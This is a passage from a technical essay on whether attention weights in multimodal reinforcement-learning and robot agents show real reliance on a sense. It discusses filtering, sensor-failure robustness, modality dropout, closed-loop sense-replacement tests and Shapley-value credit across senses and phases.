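This is still good evidence. The agent kept playing with the altered weights, so small errors could build up. If places with small weights had made large contributions, as sound did in the example with a weight of 0.1, deleting them should have hurt the agent's play much more. Mott and colleagues also blurred the picture one spot at a time, and the spots where blurring changed the agent's policy corresponded well with the places one query attended to. The spots where it changed the agent's estimate of future reward matched a different query, so even in this agent, what a weight explains depends on the output.

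The test is less informative about attention over senses. The agent sums the features from all places, so the same downstream weights apply to every place, and only larger features can make up for a small attention weight. An agent that concatenates its senses has separate downstream weights for each one, which makes it much easier to amplify a sense that gets little attention.

Removing small weights also can't show that the agent uses everything with a large weight. The agent could have ignored some places with high weights, and the result would have been the same. Some queries spread their attention widely, so few of their weights may fall below a tenth of the largest, and the cutoff would then remove little. Mott and colleagues do not report how much of the total attention it removed.

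The places on the map are not quite separate either. The vision network mixes neighbouring places and has its own memory, so a bright spot can contain information from elsewhere in the picture or from an earlier frame.

With only two senses, the same cutoff would remove sound whenever its weight fell below about 0.09. In the mining episode, it would remove sound after the signal, when the weight was already close to zero. It would keep sound once the weight rose past 0.09 on the way to the ore, which is the part of the plot that most needs testing.

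## How attention filters irrelevant input, and how far

An attention layer that filters out useless input may help an agent learn faster, store less noise in its memory, or keep working when a sensor fails. Each benefit needs its own test, because an agent can have one without the others.

### What a small weight does

A small attention weight shrinks a sense's features before they reach memory. Suppose a sound feature is pure noise with a typical size of 1, and the LSTM multiplies it by 2. With an attention weight of 0.5, the noise adds about 1.0 to the LSTM's computation, but with a weight of 0.02, it adds only about 0.04.

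The small weight also slows down learning from the noise. Let x be the sound feature, α its attention weight and w the LSTM's learned number for sound, so that sound adds wαx to the LSTM's input. If g is the rate at which the loss rises with that input, then

∂L/∂w = g α x

∂L/∂x = g α w

The upper gradient trains the LSTM, and the lower one trains the filters that turn the spectrogram into features. Both shrink in proportion to α. One training step with learning rate η changes w by −ηgαx, so αw, the strength of the whole route from sound to memory, changes by −ηgα²x. When α is 0.5, α² is 0.25, and when α is 0.1, α² is 0.01. Noise will sometimes coincide with a reward by chance, and an agent without a filter then adjusts w as if the sound had mattered. A small α makes these mistaken adjustments smaller.

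In practice the effect on learning may be weaker. Common optimizers such as Adam divide each parameter's steps by the typical size of its recent gradients, which cancels much of one factor of α if α stays small for long. Noise can also affect the agent through the computation of the attention weights.

A soft attention weight does little to guarantee that irrelevant input is filtered out, because it never reaches zero and later layers may have learned to amplify what it lets through. Filtering also requires a weight that can become small. Saito and colleagues describe the attention step in their imitation-trained egg-cooking robot as a filter, but it always lets through at least half of every input.

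The benefit for memory is easiest to see in the plain corridor with a hissing microphone. With a forget gate of 0.95, as before, the memory entry that stores a high tone shrinks from 1 to 0.6 by the fork. Suppose each step also adds fresh hiss with a standard deviation of 1, scaled by the attention weight α and by an input gate of 0.3. After ten steps, the accumulated hiss has a standard deviation of 0.77α. If α is 0.5, this is 0.38, enough to flip the sign of the stored tone in about 6% of runs. If α is 0.02, it is 0.015, which is too small to flip the sign in practice.

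An LSTM without attention could keep the hiss out of memory by closing its input gate, but that gate scales the combined content from all the senses, so closing it would block video too. The LSTM could avoid this by storing sound and video in separate memory entries. Attention is therefore a convenient way to keep irrelevant input out of memory, but not the only one. There is little evidence that it does this in a trained agent, and most of it comes from the mining episode, where the attention layer blocked sound only after the signal.

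### The door puzzle

The evidence for faster learning is better. Omidshafiei and colleagues built a puzzle that the agent can solve without sound. The agent starts in a two-dimensional world with two locked doors and a key, all in fixed places. The key's colour is random and shows which door it opens. The agent hears a fixed sound when it is next to the key and noise everywhere else. The key disappears when the agent picks it up, so the agent must remember the colour to open the matching door and earn a reward of 1. Opening either door ends the game, so the agent gets only one try.

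They compared CASL with networks that lacked attention, sound, an LSTM or options (the learned sub-policies).

| Network | Result in the door puzzle |
|---|---|
| no LSTM, no options; with or without sound | kept opening the same door |
| options but no LSTM | better, but never optimal |
| options and LSTM, video only | optimal |
| options and LSTM, video and sound | optimal, but slower than video only |
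| CASL: options, LSTM, video, sound and attention | optimal, with about half the training data of the others |

Adding sound without attention slowed learning, as one would expect if the network had to learn to ignore the noise. Adding attention more than offset the slowdown.

Filtering cannot be the whole explanation. An agent that blocked sound perfectly would learn only from video, like the video-only network, and CASL learned faster than that network. CASL probably got something useful from the sound, which signals that the agent has reached the key, long before any reward arrives. The attention layer might also have made training easier in some way unrelated to sound.

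Replacing the sound with noise everywhere, even beside the key, would separate these effects. If CASL then learned as fast as the video-only network, the layer would be an effective filter, and any advantage CASL had with the real sound would come from using that sound. Omidshafiei and colleagues didn't run this control. They also don't show the attention weights for the puzzle, so it is unclear whether CASL gave the sound less weight at all. CASL doesn't always learn faster, since it did poorly in Ma and colleagues' navigation task, where either sense alone was enough.

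Omidshafiei and colleagues next moved the key to a random position and started each network from the options it had learned in the original puzzle. These options raised every network's initial return by nearly 0.2, so attention did not cause that gain. CASL again learned fastest, but its final score was only slightly higher than that of the network with sound and no attention.

The CASL paper concludes that attention accelerates transfer to new tasks. But CASL had already learned faster in the original puzzle, and the same advantage could have reappeared in the new one. Showing that attention helps with transfer in particular would require training every network from scratch on the random positions and comparing how much time the earlier training saved each one.

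### Atari scores without matching controls

CASL used a single option in the Atari games, so its sub-policies could not account for its scores. It averaged 900 points in Amidar over 30 test runs and scored 32,985 in H.E.R.O. The other agents whose scores Omidshafiei and colleagues list received only video.

| Agent | Input | Sub-policies or sub-goals | Amidar | H.E.R.O. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | video | no | 740 | 19,950 |
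| A3C | video | no | 284 | 28,766 |
| GA3C | video | no | 218 | not given |
| CASL, one option | video and sound | no | 900 | 32,985 |
| A2OC | video | yes | 880 | 20,100 |
| FeUdal Networks | video | yes | over 2,500 | about 36,000 |

Omidshafiei and colleagues call these results preliminary and warn that they are "not direct comparisons", because their agent had an extra sense. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because CASL differs from each of the other agents in its input, its network and often its training method. The training method alone can make a large difference, as it does between DQN and A3C in Amidar, where both receive the same kind of input.

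Two controls are missing. A version of the agent with video only would show how much sound helps, and a version with video and sound but no attention would show how much the attention layer adds. A third version, given the soundtrack of a different game, would test filtering directly, because its sound would be realistic but useless.

### Sensors that fail

A sensor can fail by producing noise or by going silent. A filter can remove noise, but no weighting can restore the information missing from a silent sensor. The agent then has to get that information from another sense or from memory.

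The best evidence on noise comes from supervised learning, where a network learns from correct answers. In *Sensor Transformation Attention Networks*, Braun, Neil and colleagues (2017) trained networks to transcribe spoken digits from two or three copies of the same recording, each with its own changing noise. A small recurrent network scored each copy, and softmax turned the scores into weights. When one copy grew noisier, its weight fell after one to five frames, or roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds. The weights also tracked sudden bursts and regular waves of noise, neither of which had occurred in training.

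Changing the weights helps here because the noise levels can change. Suppose one copy has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 2. Weighting them equally leaves noise of about 1.03, which is worse than using the cleaner copy alone. Weights of 0.94 and 0.06 reduce it to 0.49. If the noise levels then swap, the weights must swap too, so no fixed weights would be right at both times.

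Braun and colleagues' main baseline was a fair comparison, since it trained on the same noise but joined the copies end to end instead of using attention. It made about twice as many errors on noisy digits as the attention model. On a different dataset of spoken sentences, attention's advantage shrank to 13% with two copies and 17% with three.

Another of their comparisons is less fair. They attached the scoring networks to a larger speech recogniser without retraining it, and the combined system had a word error rate of 26.1% on noisy newspaper sentences, against 53.5% for the recogniser alone. But the combined system received two noisy copies of each sentence and the recogniser alone received one, so some of the improvement must come from the second copy.

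Each of these networks took only audio or only video, and its inputs all carried the same content, so it only had to find the cleaner copy. An agent with a camera and a microphone has to judge whether a sound matters, because even a clean sound may be useless.

*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tests how a team trained by reward performs when its sound input is cut. Two agents must meet at a beacon in a maze. One can see the maze but not the beacon, and the other can only hear the beacon. The attention layer weights the agents, and because each agent has one sense, it also weights the senses. After training, the researchers silenced the microphone for half the steps.

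| How the network combines the agents | Success with sound | Success with sound missing half the time | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention | 91.4% | 85.2% | 6.8% |
| concatenation | 82.1% | 30.9% | 62.4% |

The paper attributes the robustness to the recurrent model, which can maintain a belief about the beacon while the beacon is silent. But the concatenation baseline has the same recurrent model, so this cannot explain the gap between the two agents. The only stated difference is how they combine the inputs.

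It is hard to see how attention would produce such a gap, though. Softmax does not automatically discount a silent sensor. If silence gave sound a score of 0 and vision had a score of 1, sound would still get 27% of the weight. The paper doesn't report the weights during the silences. It also describes deployed agents as updating their beliefs only from their own observations. In that case the layer would have only one input, whose weight would always be 1. Unless the agents shared their observations during the test, attention could not have filtered anything, so the gap is weak evidence despite its size.

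Ichiwara, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Improvement of interpretability and noise robustness of deep predictive learning*, used imitation learning to train a robot to insert furniture parts using vision and force sensing. Each sense has its own network, and learned weights scale the outputs of these networks before another network combines them. The robot moved stably when noise affected a sense that had little weight at the time.

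This is the easiest case for a filter, because the noisy sense already has little weight. Noise in the sense with the most weight is harder to filter, since the weights must first shift away from it. Hitachi, which developed the method with Waseda University, describes stable chair assembly even when the robot's view was blocked or an unexpected force pushed on it, but gives no success rates. If the view is blocked while the robot is lining up a part, it cannot locate the part by shifting weight to the force sensor.

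Noguchi, Yamamoto and colleagues write in *AI Robotics Extending Autonomous Capabilities for On-site Work* that the conventional alternative feeds all the senses into a single module, where irrelevant readings act as noise. The new design adds both separate networks for the senses and weights between them. Testing a version with separate networks but equal weights would show how much of the stability comes from attention.

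### Passing on only the chosen inputs

Hard selection discards some inputs entirely instead of giving them small weights. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) applies it to parts of an image rather than to senses. The agent cuts each image into 529 overlapping patches. For each patch, an attention step computes weights over all the patches that sum to one. The agent then adds up the weight each patch receives and keeps the ten with the highest totals. An LSTM controller receives only the positions of those ten patches, 20 numbers in all.

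Picking a top ten is not a smooth operation, so backpropagation cannot train it directly. Tang and colleagues instead used an evolutionary method, which tries many variants of the network and builds on those that earn the most reward. This was practical because the network has only 3,667 learned parameters.

The agent trained on a car-racing game and then played it with altered scenery, without retraining. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes, with standard deviations.

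| Agent | Original | Changed colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hard selection | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |
| world model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |

The agent with hard selection lost at most about 5% of its score, while each of the other three lost a large part of its score in at least one altered version. Those three process the whole image and have about 450,000 to 4.7 million learned parameters. The agent with hard selection is also far smaller, and its controller receives only the positions of the ten selected patches, not their colours or shapes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Testing an agent that passes the contents of the ten patches to its controller would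 show how much selection contributes by itself.

Hard selection guarantees that the features of an unselected patch never enter the controller, so later layers can't amplify them. But a distracting patch can still affect which ten patches are selected, even if it isn't one of them, because every patch contributes to the selection scores.

Attention can fail completely as a filter. In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tang and Ha, 2020), the racing agent failed when videos replaced the grass. On a background of pure noise, it selected random patches of noise instead of the road. The agent must always choose ten patches, so it cannot reject everything.

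An agent trained on the noisy background from the start got round the track, though not very well. It still selected only patches of noise, and appeared to work out where the road was from how many of them lay on each side of it. The useful information came from the road, so a picture of the selected patches would point to the wrong part of the scene.

In *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto, 2025), the agent divides the image into regions of similar colour and passes the controller only two numbers, the coordinates of one region's centre. It matched or beat the patch-based agent with 62% fewer learned parameters. The position is enough because training leads the attention step to choose the same kind of region every time, such as the track. If it chose another kind, the controller couldn't tell, unless that kind always appeared in its own part of the screen.

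### Dropping senses during training

Another approach leaves the sensors unfiltered but trains the policy with some of them missing. In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017) call their version Sensor Dropout, which removes whole sensors during training. An extra loss keeps the policy's actions similar whichever sensors are available, so that the vehicle does not jerk when one fails.

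Dropout filters nothing once training is over, so the policy still receives the full input from an irrelevant sensor that works properly. Dropout does train the policy on inputs with a sense missing, so such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. This prepares the policy only for failures like the ones in training, and a policy that has learned to cope with a blank camera may still do badly with a flickering one. Dropout also cannot replace information that only one sense provides, such as the type of ore in the mining game.

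In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot by imitation on six tasks, such as folding a towel and unplugging a cable. The robot's inputs were cameras, motor currents and a written instruction. During training, their method repeatedly removed whichever modality had the most attention, and it used an entropy bonus to keep the attention weights even. In the test, the robot lost all its cameras for a random 10% of the short runs of movement it planned. If a task took 20 such runs, the robot would lose vision at least once in 88% of attempts.

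| Training | Successes with all senses | Successes with vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| targeted dropout with entropy bonus | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| random dropout without entropy bonus | 4 of 30 | not tested |

Targeted dropout clearly protected the robot against brief losses of vision, but it may have made the robot worse at precise work. With dropout, the robot never grasped the tab of a zip it had to close, while the ordinary policy closed the zip in three of five attempts. With only five attempts per task, this difference could be chance.

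The comparison with random dropout is much harder to interpret. Shikada and colleagues acknowledge that the two policies differ in both how they choose the modality to drop and the entropy bonus, and they did not test random dropout with vision missing. The bonus alone could explain the balanced attention. It had already lowered the weight on vision to 0.37 before any dropout began, and the weight was 0.37 again at the end of training, compared with 0.95 under random dropout. An even split of attention also does not prove that the policy relies on its senses equally. Practice without vision might have protected the robot just as well even if attention had stayed uneven.

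### Useful signals that arrive unexpectedly

Tang and colleagues took the idea for their agent from inattentional blindness, people's tendency to miss things in plain sight while they concentrate on something else. This tendency is useful in a filter as long as the missed things are irrelevant. In the mining game, ignoring sound after the signal may protect the agent's memory of the ore. But if the ore then changed from gold to iron, ignoring sound would make the agent fetch the wrong tool.

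CASL's attention layer can react to a surprise, but how much it reacts depends on how strongly memory counteracts it. In the invented agent, where the memory term was −0.8, a loud sound raised the weight on sound from 0.12 to 0.46. If the memory term were −3, tanh would be almost flat at that point, and the same sound would raise the weight only from 0.052 to 0.056, letting through about an eighth as much of the sound.

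A filter that computed its weights from memory alone would be even worse at detecting surprises, but a useless sound could not disturb the weights at the moment it played. A filter has to process input from a sense to detect anything important in it, which also lets irrelevant input affect the agent.

With hard selection, an agent that does not select an alarm loses all of the alarm's features. A soft weight of 0.05 still lets a twentieth of the alarm through, and later layers can respond if they have learned to amplify it. Dropout leaves every working sense open, so it avoids this problem but also lets in all the noise.

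The filter can also fail during training. If sound is useless at first, a small weight on it slows learning from the noise, but it also slows learning from sound if the task later changes so that sound is essential. The transfer test in the door puzzle doesn't cover this case, since the sound by the key meant the same thing before and after the change. A harder test would be to train CASL with useless sound, then make the sound necessary, and compare it with a network that has no attention layer. CASL might well learn more slowly.

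## Replacing a sense while the agent acts

To check an attention plot, researchers can replace the input from one sense for part of an episode while the agent keeps acting, then compare its success with its success in an undisturbed run. If the weight on sound is high for ten steps, but replacing the sound during those steps leaves the agent just as successful, the high weight did not mean that sound was contributing to success. This closed-loop test changes only what the sensors deliver, unlike attention knockout, which cuts connections inside the network.

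The agent's later observations have to come from wherever it ends up. Suppose a robot loses its camera for ten steps and drifts 3 cm to the left. When the camera comes back, it must show the view from the new position, so that the robot has a chance to correct the drift. A recording of the original run doesn't contain that view, so the test needs a simulator or a real robot.

### What to put in place of a sense

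A trained network needs a value for every input, so researchers have to replace any input they remove. Kim and Park replaced camera images with the average image for a group of tasks, uniform grey, a blurred copy of the current image, or random noise. They replaced the robot's joint state with its average and the written instruction with an empty string. These replacements remove different amounts of information. A blurred image may still show roughly where a large object is, so a robot that succeeds with one may still be using its camera.

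An unnatural replacement can also introduce errors of its own. When Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, an image classifier's answers shifted towards unrelated classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", even when the blacked-out parts were unimportant. The classifier seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares. The researchers then tried eight different fill colours in a common method for finding the important parts of a picture, and the results agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

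Training the classifier on pictures with missing parts reduced the problem. Switching to a transformer also reduced it, because researchers can drop a region's tokens instead of painting over the region. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) still lists all-zero and average inputs among the replacements that can distort a model's predictions.

Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time with its camera, 60% with ordinary-looking images that contain no information about the task, and 20% with a black screen. The black screen lowers its success rate by 70 percentage points, but only 30 of those come from the missing information, and the other 40 come from the robot's reaction to an input it has never seen before.

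Sound can be easier to replace, because silence is sometimes a normal part of the task. In *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation*, the target object's sound stops partway through an episode, so the reward-trained agent has often encountered silence. With sounds it had not heard in training, it found the object in 24.8% of episodes, and in 14.7% it reached the object after the sound had stopped. *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2026) reports that agents tend to lose their way once the sound stops. In these tests the agents had already heard the sound, so the results don't measure how well they would do if they had never heard it.

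Swapping a signal for its opposite is a better test of whether an agent follows it than silence is. In the plain corridor, silence lowers the robot's average reward from 1 to 0.5, and the opposite tone lowers it to 0. A robot confused by a strange input might also score 0.5, but only one that follows the tone would go the wrong way every time.

When two senses carry the same information, a realistic replacement for one can hide the agent's reliance on it. Suppose the tone sounds at the fork, where a lamp shows the same direction, and the robot has learned to follow the tone and ignore the lamp. If researchers replace the tone with one drawn at random, it contradicts the lamp half the time, which never happened in training, and the robot's success rate falls to 0.5. If they draw only tones that match the lamp, the replacement is always correct, so the robot succeeds every time and the tone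 seems unnecessary, even though the robot follows nothing else.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* recommends replacements that fit the remaining inputs, to avoid impossible combinations. This approach is suited to finding what information is enough to reproduce the agent's choices. *BXRL* (2026) describes the result as the informational value of each input for making good decisions. The random tone is better for finding out which sensor the network responds to, provided that the contradiction between the tone and the other inputs doesn't itself disrupt the robot's behavior.

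### The next action and the outcome

Researchers can also test a sense without running new episodes. They give the network the same moment twice, once with the sense and once without it, and measure how much the next action changes. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test at every step to four robot policies trained by imitation, replacing the images or the joint state with zeros.

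In one of them, X-VLA, removing the images changed the action by 0.67 on average in the LIBERO tasks, and removing the joint state changed it by 1.59, so the images accounted for about 30% of the combined change. In simulated tasks with a different robot, they accounted for 93%.

Zhang and colleagues also used these differences to correct the robot's movements. Corrections based mainly on the images raised X-VLA's success rate in LIBERO from 96.05% to 96.50%. Corrections based mainly on the joint state lowered it to 77.35%, although the joint state had the larger effect on the action. This suggests that the input with the largest effect on the action may not be the most useful one, though the experiment did not test which inputs X-VLA needs.

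Replacing a sense can affect the next action and the outcome differently because errors may shrink or grow as the agent continues. Suppose losing the camera for one step shifts a robot's hand by 20 mm, and the next image lets it correct the whole error. Losing the joint state shifts each movement by only 1 mm, but always in the same direction, so after 50 steps the hand is 50 mm off and misses the handle. The camera scores 20 times as high as the joint state on the next-action test, but only losing the joint state makes the robot fail. The test also misses anything the agent stores for later, such as the tone in the corridor.

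Success rates also don't distinguish between kinds of failure. *DeRail* (2026) replaced the instructions of several robot policies with "remain still." In many runs on the Object tasks, the robot kept handling objects but carried out a different task from the original. A success rate counts this the same as standing still, so it helps to record what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded.

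### Sharing credit between senses

Replacing one sense at a time can miss both of two redundant senses, as the tone and the lamp showed. The Shapley value avoids this by testing each sense in every combination with the others. Let V(S) be the agent's average success when the senses in the set S are intact and researchers replace all the rest. With n senses, the Shapley value of sense i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ]

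The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of senses in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the senses in S come before i when someone adds the senses in a random order. With two senses, each of the two possible orders has a weight of one half:

φ_tone = ½ [ V(tone) − V(neither) ] + ½ [ V(both) − V(lamp) ]

If either cue is enough, this gives the same 0.25 as before. Suppose instead that the robot needs both cues, because a high tone means left when the lamp is green and right when it is red, and a low tone means the reverse. With only one cue, the robot can only guess, so the tone's Shapley value is ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5), again 0.25.

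The Shapley value therefore can't distinguish cues that duplicate each other from cues that work only together. A second number can, the *interaction*:

I = V(both) − V(tone) − V(lamp) + V(neither)

| | Neither | Tone only | Lamp only | Both | Loss from removing the tone | Shapley value of the tone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
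| The robot needs both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 |

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the Shapley value with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats. Any two parties together have a majority, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even the party with two seats.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* applies the idea to an agent's long-run performance. The method hides some of the agent's inputs, lets it act on the rest, and uses the expected return as V. The local version hides the inputs in only one situation, much like silencing a microphone for one step. The global version hides them everywhere, much like unplugging the microphone for the whole episode.

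They contrast this with crediting inputs for the agent's prediction of its return. In a small grid where going north is always best, knowing its row changes the return the agent predicts, but not what it does or the return it gets. In one square the agent predicts 8.5 with no information about its position and 8 once it knows its row, so the row gets a value of −0.5, even though its value measured by performance is zero.

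An input can also make an agent perform worse. In a taxi game, the agent has to collect a passenger before driving to the destination. If it knows the destination but not where the passenger is, it is more likely to head for the destination too early.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Treating each sense as a single input keeps that number small, but dividing the episode into stretches of time quickly makes it large again.

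### Which sense matters in which phase

Kim and Park measured Shapley values by sense and time in OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action policy trained by imitation. They used 30 simulated LIBERO tasks, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal groups. The policy receives images from an outside camera and a wrist camera, the joint state, and an instruction. It plans eight movements at a time, so they could change its inputs only when it made a new plan.

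For each task, Kim and Park recorded one successful run and divided it into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements changed markedly. A block is one input during one phase, so a task with four inputs and five phases has 20 blocks. Testing every combination of 20 blocks would take about a million conditions, so they drew 128 random orders instead. For each order, they began with every block replaced and restored the blocks one by one. The robot attempted the task once with every block replaced and again after each restoration, always from the same starting position, for a total of 128 × 21 = 2,688 attempts. In artificial problems with known answers, 128 orders gave an average error below 0.03.

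In the Spatial tasks, the wrist camera contributed most early on, and the joint state became more important later. In the Object tasks, the outside camera contributed more towards the end. In the Goal tasks, the instruction mattered early, followed by the wrist camera and the joint state. The dominant modality changed from one phase to the next at least once in 25 of the 30 tasks.

Some of those changes may be small. Kim and Park counted modalities with equal scores as jointly dominant, and in 55 of the 92 changes at least one modality was dominant both before and after. In the other 37, none of the previously dominant modalities remained dominant.

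The ranking of blocks was fairly stable across the four image replacements, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. Part of this agreement arose because the replacements for the joint state and the instruction stayed the same.

To test the rankings, the researchers replaced each method's one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much the robot's success fell. They also tried keeping only those blocks and replacing everything else. Higher scores are better in both tests.

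| Ranking method | Score for deleting top blocks | Score for keeping only top blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value over all blocks | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley value within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| replacing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| change in the next action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The full Shapley ranking clearly beat the ranking by immediate change in action. The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley ranking, because both it and the deletion score depend on task success under the same replacements. Still, it is the right comparison for anyone who wants to know what success depends on. The full ranking had no clear advantage on the deletion test over the much simpler method of replacing one block at a time. It also had no clear advantage on either test over Shapley values within each phase.

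Kim and Park then looked at pairs of blocks from different phases. Among pairs with a negative interaction, restoring the later input raised success by an average of 0.025 when the earlier input was intact and 0.082 when it was missing, about 3.3 times as much. This suggests later inputs can partly make up for missing earlier ones. But a negative interaction means the later input helps more when the earlier one is missing, so selecting these pairs guaranteed the direction of the result and may have exaggerated its size.

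On a fresh set of combinations, which is a better check, the interaction averaged −0.066 in the 38 pairs that had looked redundant, +0.182 in the pairs that had looked complementary, and +0.006 in control pairs. Redundancy across phases therefore seems real in this policy, but weaker and less consistent than complementarity.

The robot could also make up for a lost input without returning to its original path. By Kim and Park's criteria, a later input compensated for an earlier loss in 81.3% of the redundant cases they examined, but the path also recovered in only 18.8%. A test that compared paths would have missed most of the cases of compensation.

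These results come from one policy in simulation, with the phases defined by one successful run per task. The phase boundaries stay at fixed times, so a block does not always cover the same behaviour. For example, a robot that loses its camera early may still be reaching when the "grasping" phase begins. Kim and Park did not compare their scores with attention weights, so their results show how to test an attention plot but not whether OpenVLA-OFT's weights would pass.

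### Matching demonstrations and failing anyway

Removing a sense can barely change an agent's errors in predicting the next action, yet greatly reduce its success at the task. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation to train a robot policy that produces each short plan in a single step instead of refining it over several. On recorded demonstrations, a version without joint state had errors in hand position between 0.93 and 1.03 times those of the full policy, so by that measure the joint state made little difference. When the robot had to act for itself, the success rate of this version fell sharply. The table gives success rates as percentages over 500 episodes per group of tasks.

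| Inputs | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |
| no joint state | 33.8 | 18.2 | 44.0 | 2.0 |
| no instruction | 82.0 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 55.2 |

When a policy is tested on a recording, the next image always comes from the demonstrator's path, whatever the policy has just proposed. Once the robot acts, its small errors take it to positions that the demonstrations do not cover. Chen and colleagues point out that LIBERO's scenes are so regular that a policy can largely work out the arm's position from the image. They tentatively suggest that an explicit joint state is easier to learn from and so works better in positions outside the demonstrations.

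The collapse may have happened because the policy without joint state moved the robot into positions from which no policy could recover, or because it could not finish the task even from good positions. To test which, Chen and colleagues saved exact snapshots of the simulation on Object tasks, from successful runs of the full policy and from failed runs without joint state. They then restarted each policy from both kinds of snapshot. Each figure below is a success rate over 36 restarts.

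| Policy after the restart | Before the grasp, from a successful run | Before the grasp, from a failed run | At the grasp, from a successful run | At the grasp, from a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | 100.0% | 94.4% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| no joint state | 38.9% | 5.6% | 50.0% | 5.6% |

The full policy completed nearly all the failed runs when it took over, so the robot could still have succeeded. The policy without joint state often failed even from good positions, so most of the problem was how it continued. Its earlier mistakes also mattered, since it did much better from the good positions than from its own. The 5.6% figure is less informative because the researchers chose those snapshots from runs this policy had already failed.

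This is strong evidence that the joint state matters for control, though the two versions may also have learned to use their cameras differently. *ReViP* (2026) similarly found that masking the joint state in existing robot policies of the same general kind lowered success in all four groups of LIBERO tasks.

### A test for the mining agent

The mining game used by Omidshafiei and colleagues is well suited to replacing the sound while the agent acts, though they did not do this. Playing iron's sound at a gold ore would avoid the problem of unnatural inputs, because gold and iron look identical to the agent and it has already encountered that picture with that sound.

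The test should cover three parts of the episode: the walk to the ore, the visit to it (which begins at t = 6 in the published episode), and the time after the agent leaves. In each part, researchers would replace the sound with silence, background noise from another episode, or the sound of an ore. They should define the parts by the agent's position rather than by time step, because an agent that hears nothing might wait beside the ore. Silencing only t = 6 might just delay the agent by a step, since it can hear the ore whenever it is close. If the sound in each part is either intact or silenced, there are only eight combinations, so the Shapley values can be computed without sampling.

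The result at the ore is easy to predict. An agent that hears nothing there has to guess, so its reward for the tool falls from 10 to an average of 0. If it hears the other ore, it should pick the wrong tool and lose 10. Any agent that has mastered the game must behave roughly this way, whatever its attention weights. The periods before and after the visit are more informative because the possible readings of the attention trace predict different results there.

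| Reading of the attention trace | Changing the sound before the visit | Changing the sound after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| The weight measures how much success depends on sound | success falls, most of all just before the ore | no effect |
| The agent listens early but stores only what it hears at the ore | no effect on the choice of tool, even if the early sound is that of an ore | no effect |
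| The weight rises because the agent sees the ore | the weight rises as usual, even in silence | no prediction |
| The drop to zero protects the agent's memory | no prediction | no effect normally, but the wrong tool if researchers keep the weight on sound high |

Several of these readings could be true at once. Given the gate results, the reading in the top row is the least likely, although replacing the sound could also reveal indirect effects that the gate measure left out.

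Testing whether the agent stores an early ore sound takes two changes in the same episode. If the real ore is gold, researchers would play iron's sound while the agent was still far away, then silence the gold. If the agent fetched the shovel, the tool for iron, it must have stored the early sound. If the gold were not silenced, its sound would probably overwrite the earlier one, and the agent would pick the correct tool whether or not it had stored the early sound.

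The test in the bottom row changes the attention layer as well as the sound. After the visit, researchers would hold the weight on sound at its level from t = 6 and play the sound of either the same ore or the other one. They need both versions because a high weight on sound leaves less weight for video, which might make the agent lose its way whichever sound it hears. If only the other ore's sound led to the wrong tool, the drop in attention to sound would have been protecting the memory. If neither sound did, the gates would have been protecting it by themselves.

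This test needs many episodes. If the agent succeeds about 95% of the time, comparing 1,000 normal episodes with 1,000 altered ones gives a standard error of about one percentage point on the difference in success rate, which is small enough to detect a modest effect of the early sound. Researchers should also repeat the test on several separately trained agents, since another agent might learn to store the sound differently.

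## Redundant senses, and how reliance develops in training

When senses are redundant, two agents can earn the same reward on the same task while relying on different senses, because the reward depends only on whether the agent acts correctly. The difference between the agents shows only when the senses disagree.

### Why reward leaves the choice open

Suppose the robot at the fork gets a tone and a lamp that always point the same way. Let a_T and a_L be the sizes of the features that its network extracts from the tone and the lamp, and let w_T and w_L be the learned numbers that multiply them. The robot's preference for the correct branch is

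y = w_T a_T + w_L a_L

and it takes that branch with probability σ(y), which is also its average reward. Only the total matters. If y is 4, the robot is right 98% of the time, whether the 4 comes from the tone, the lamp or both.

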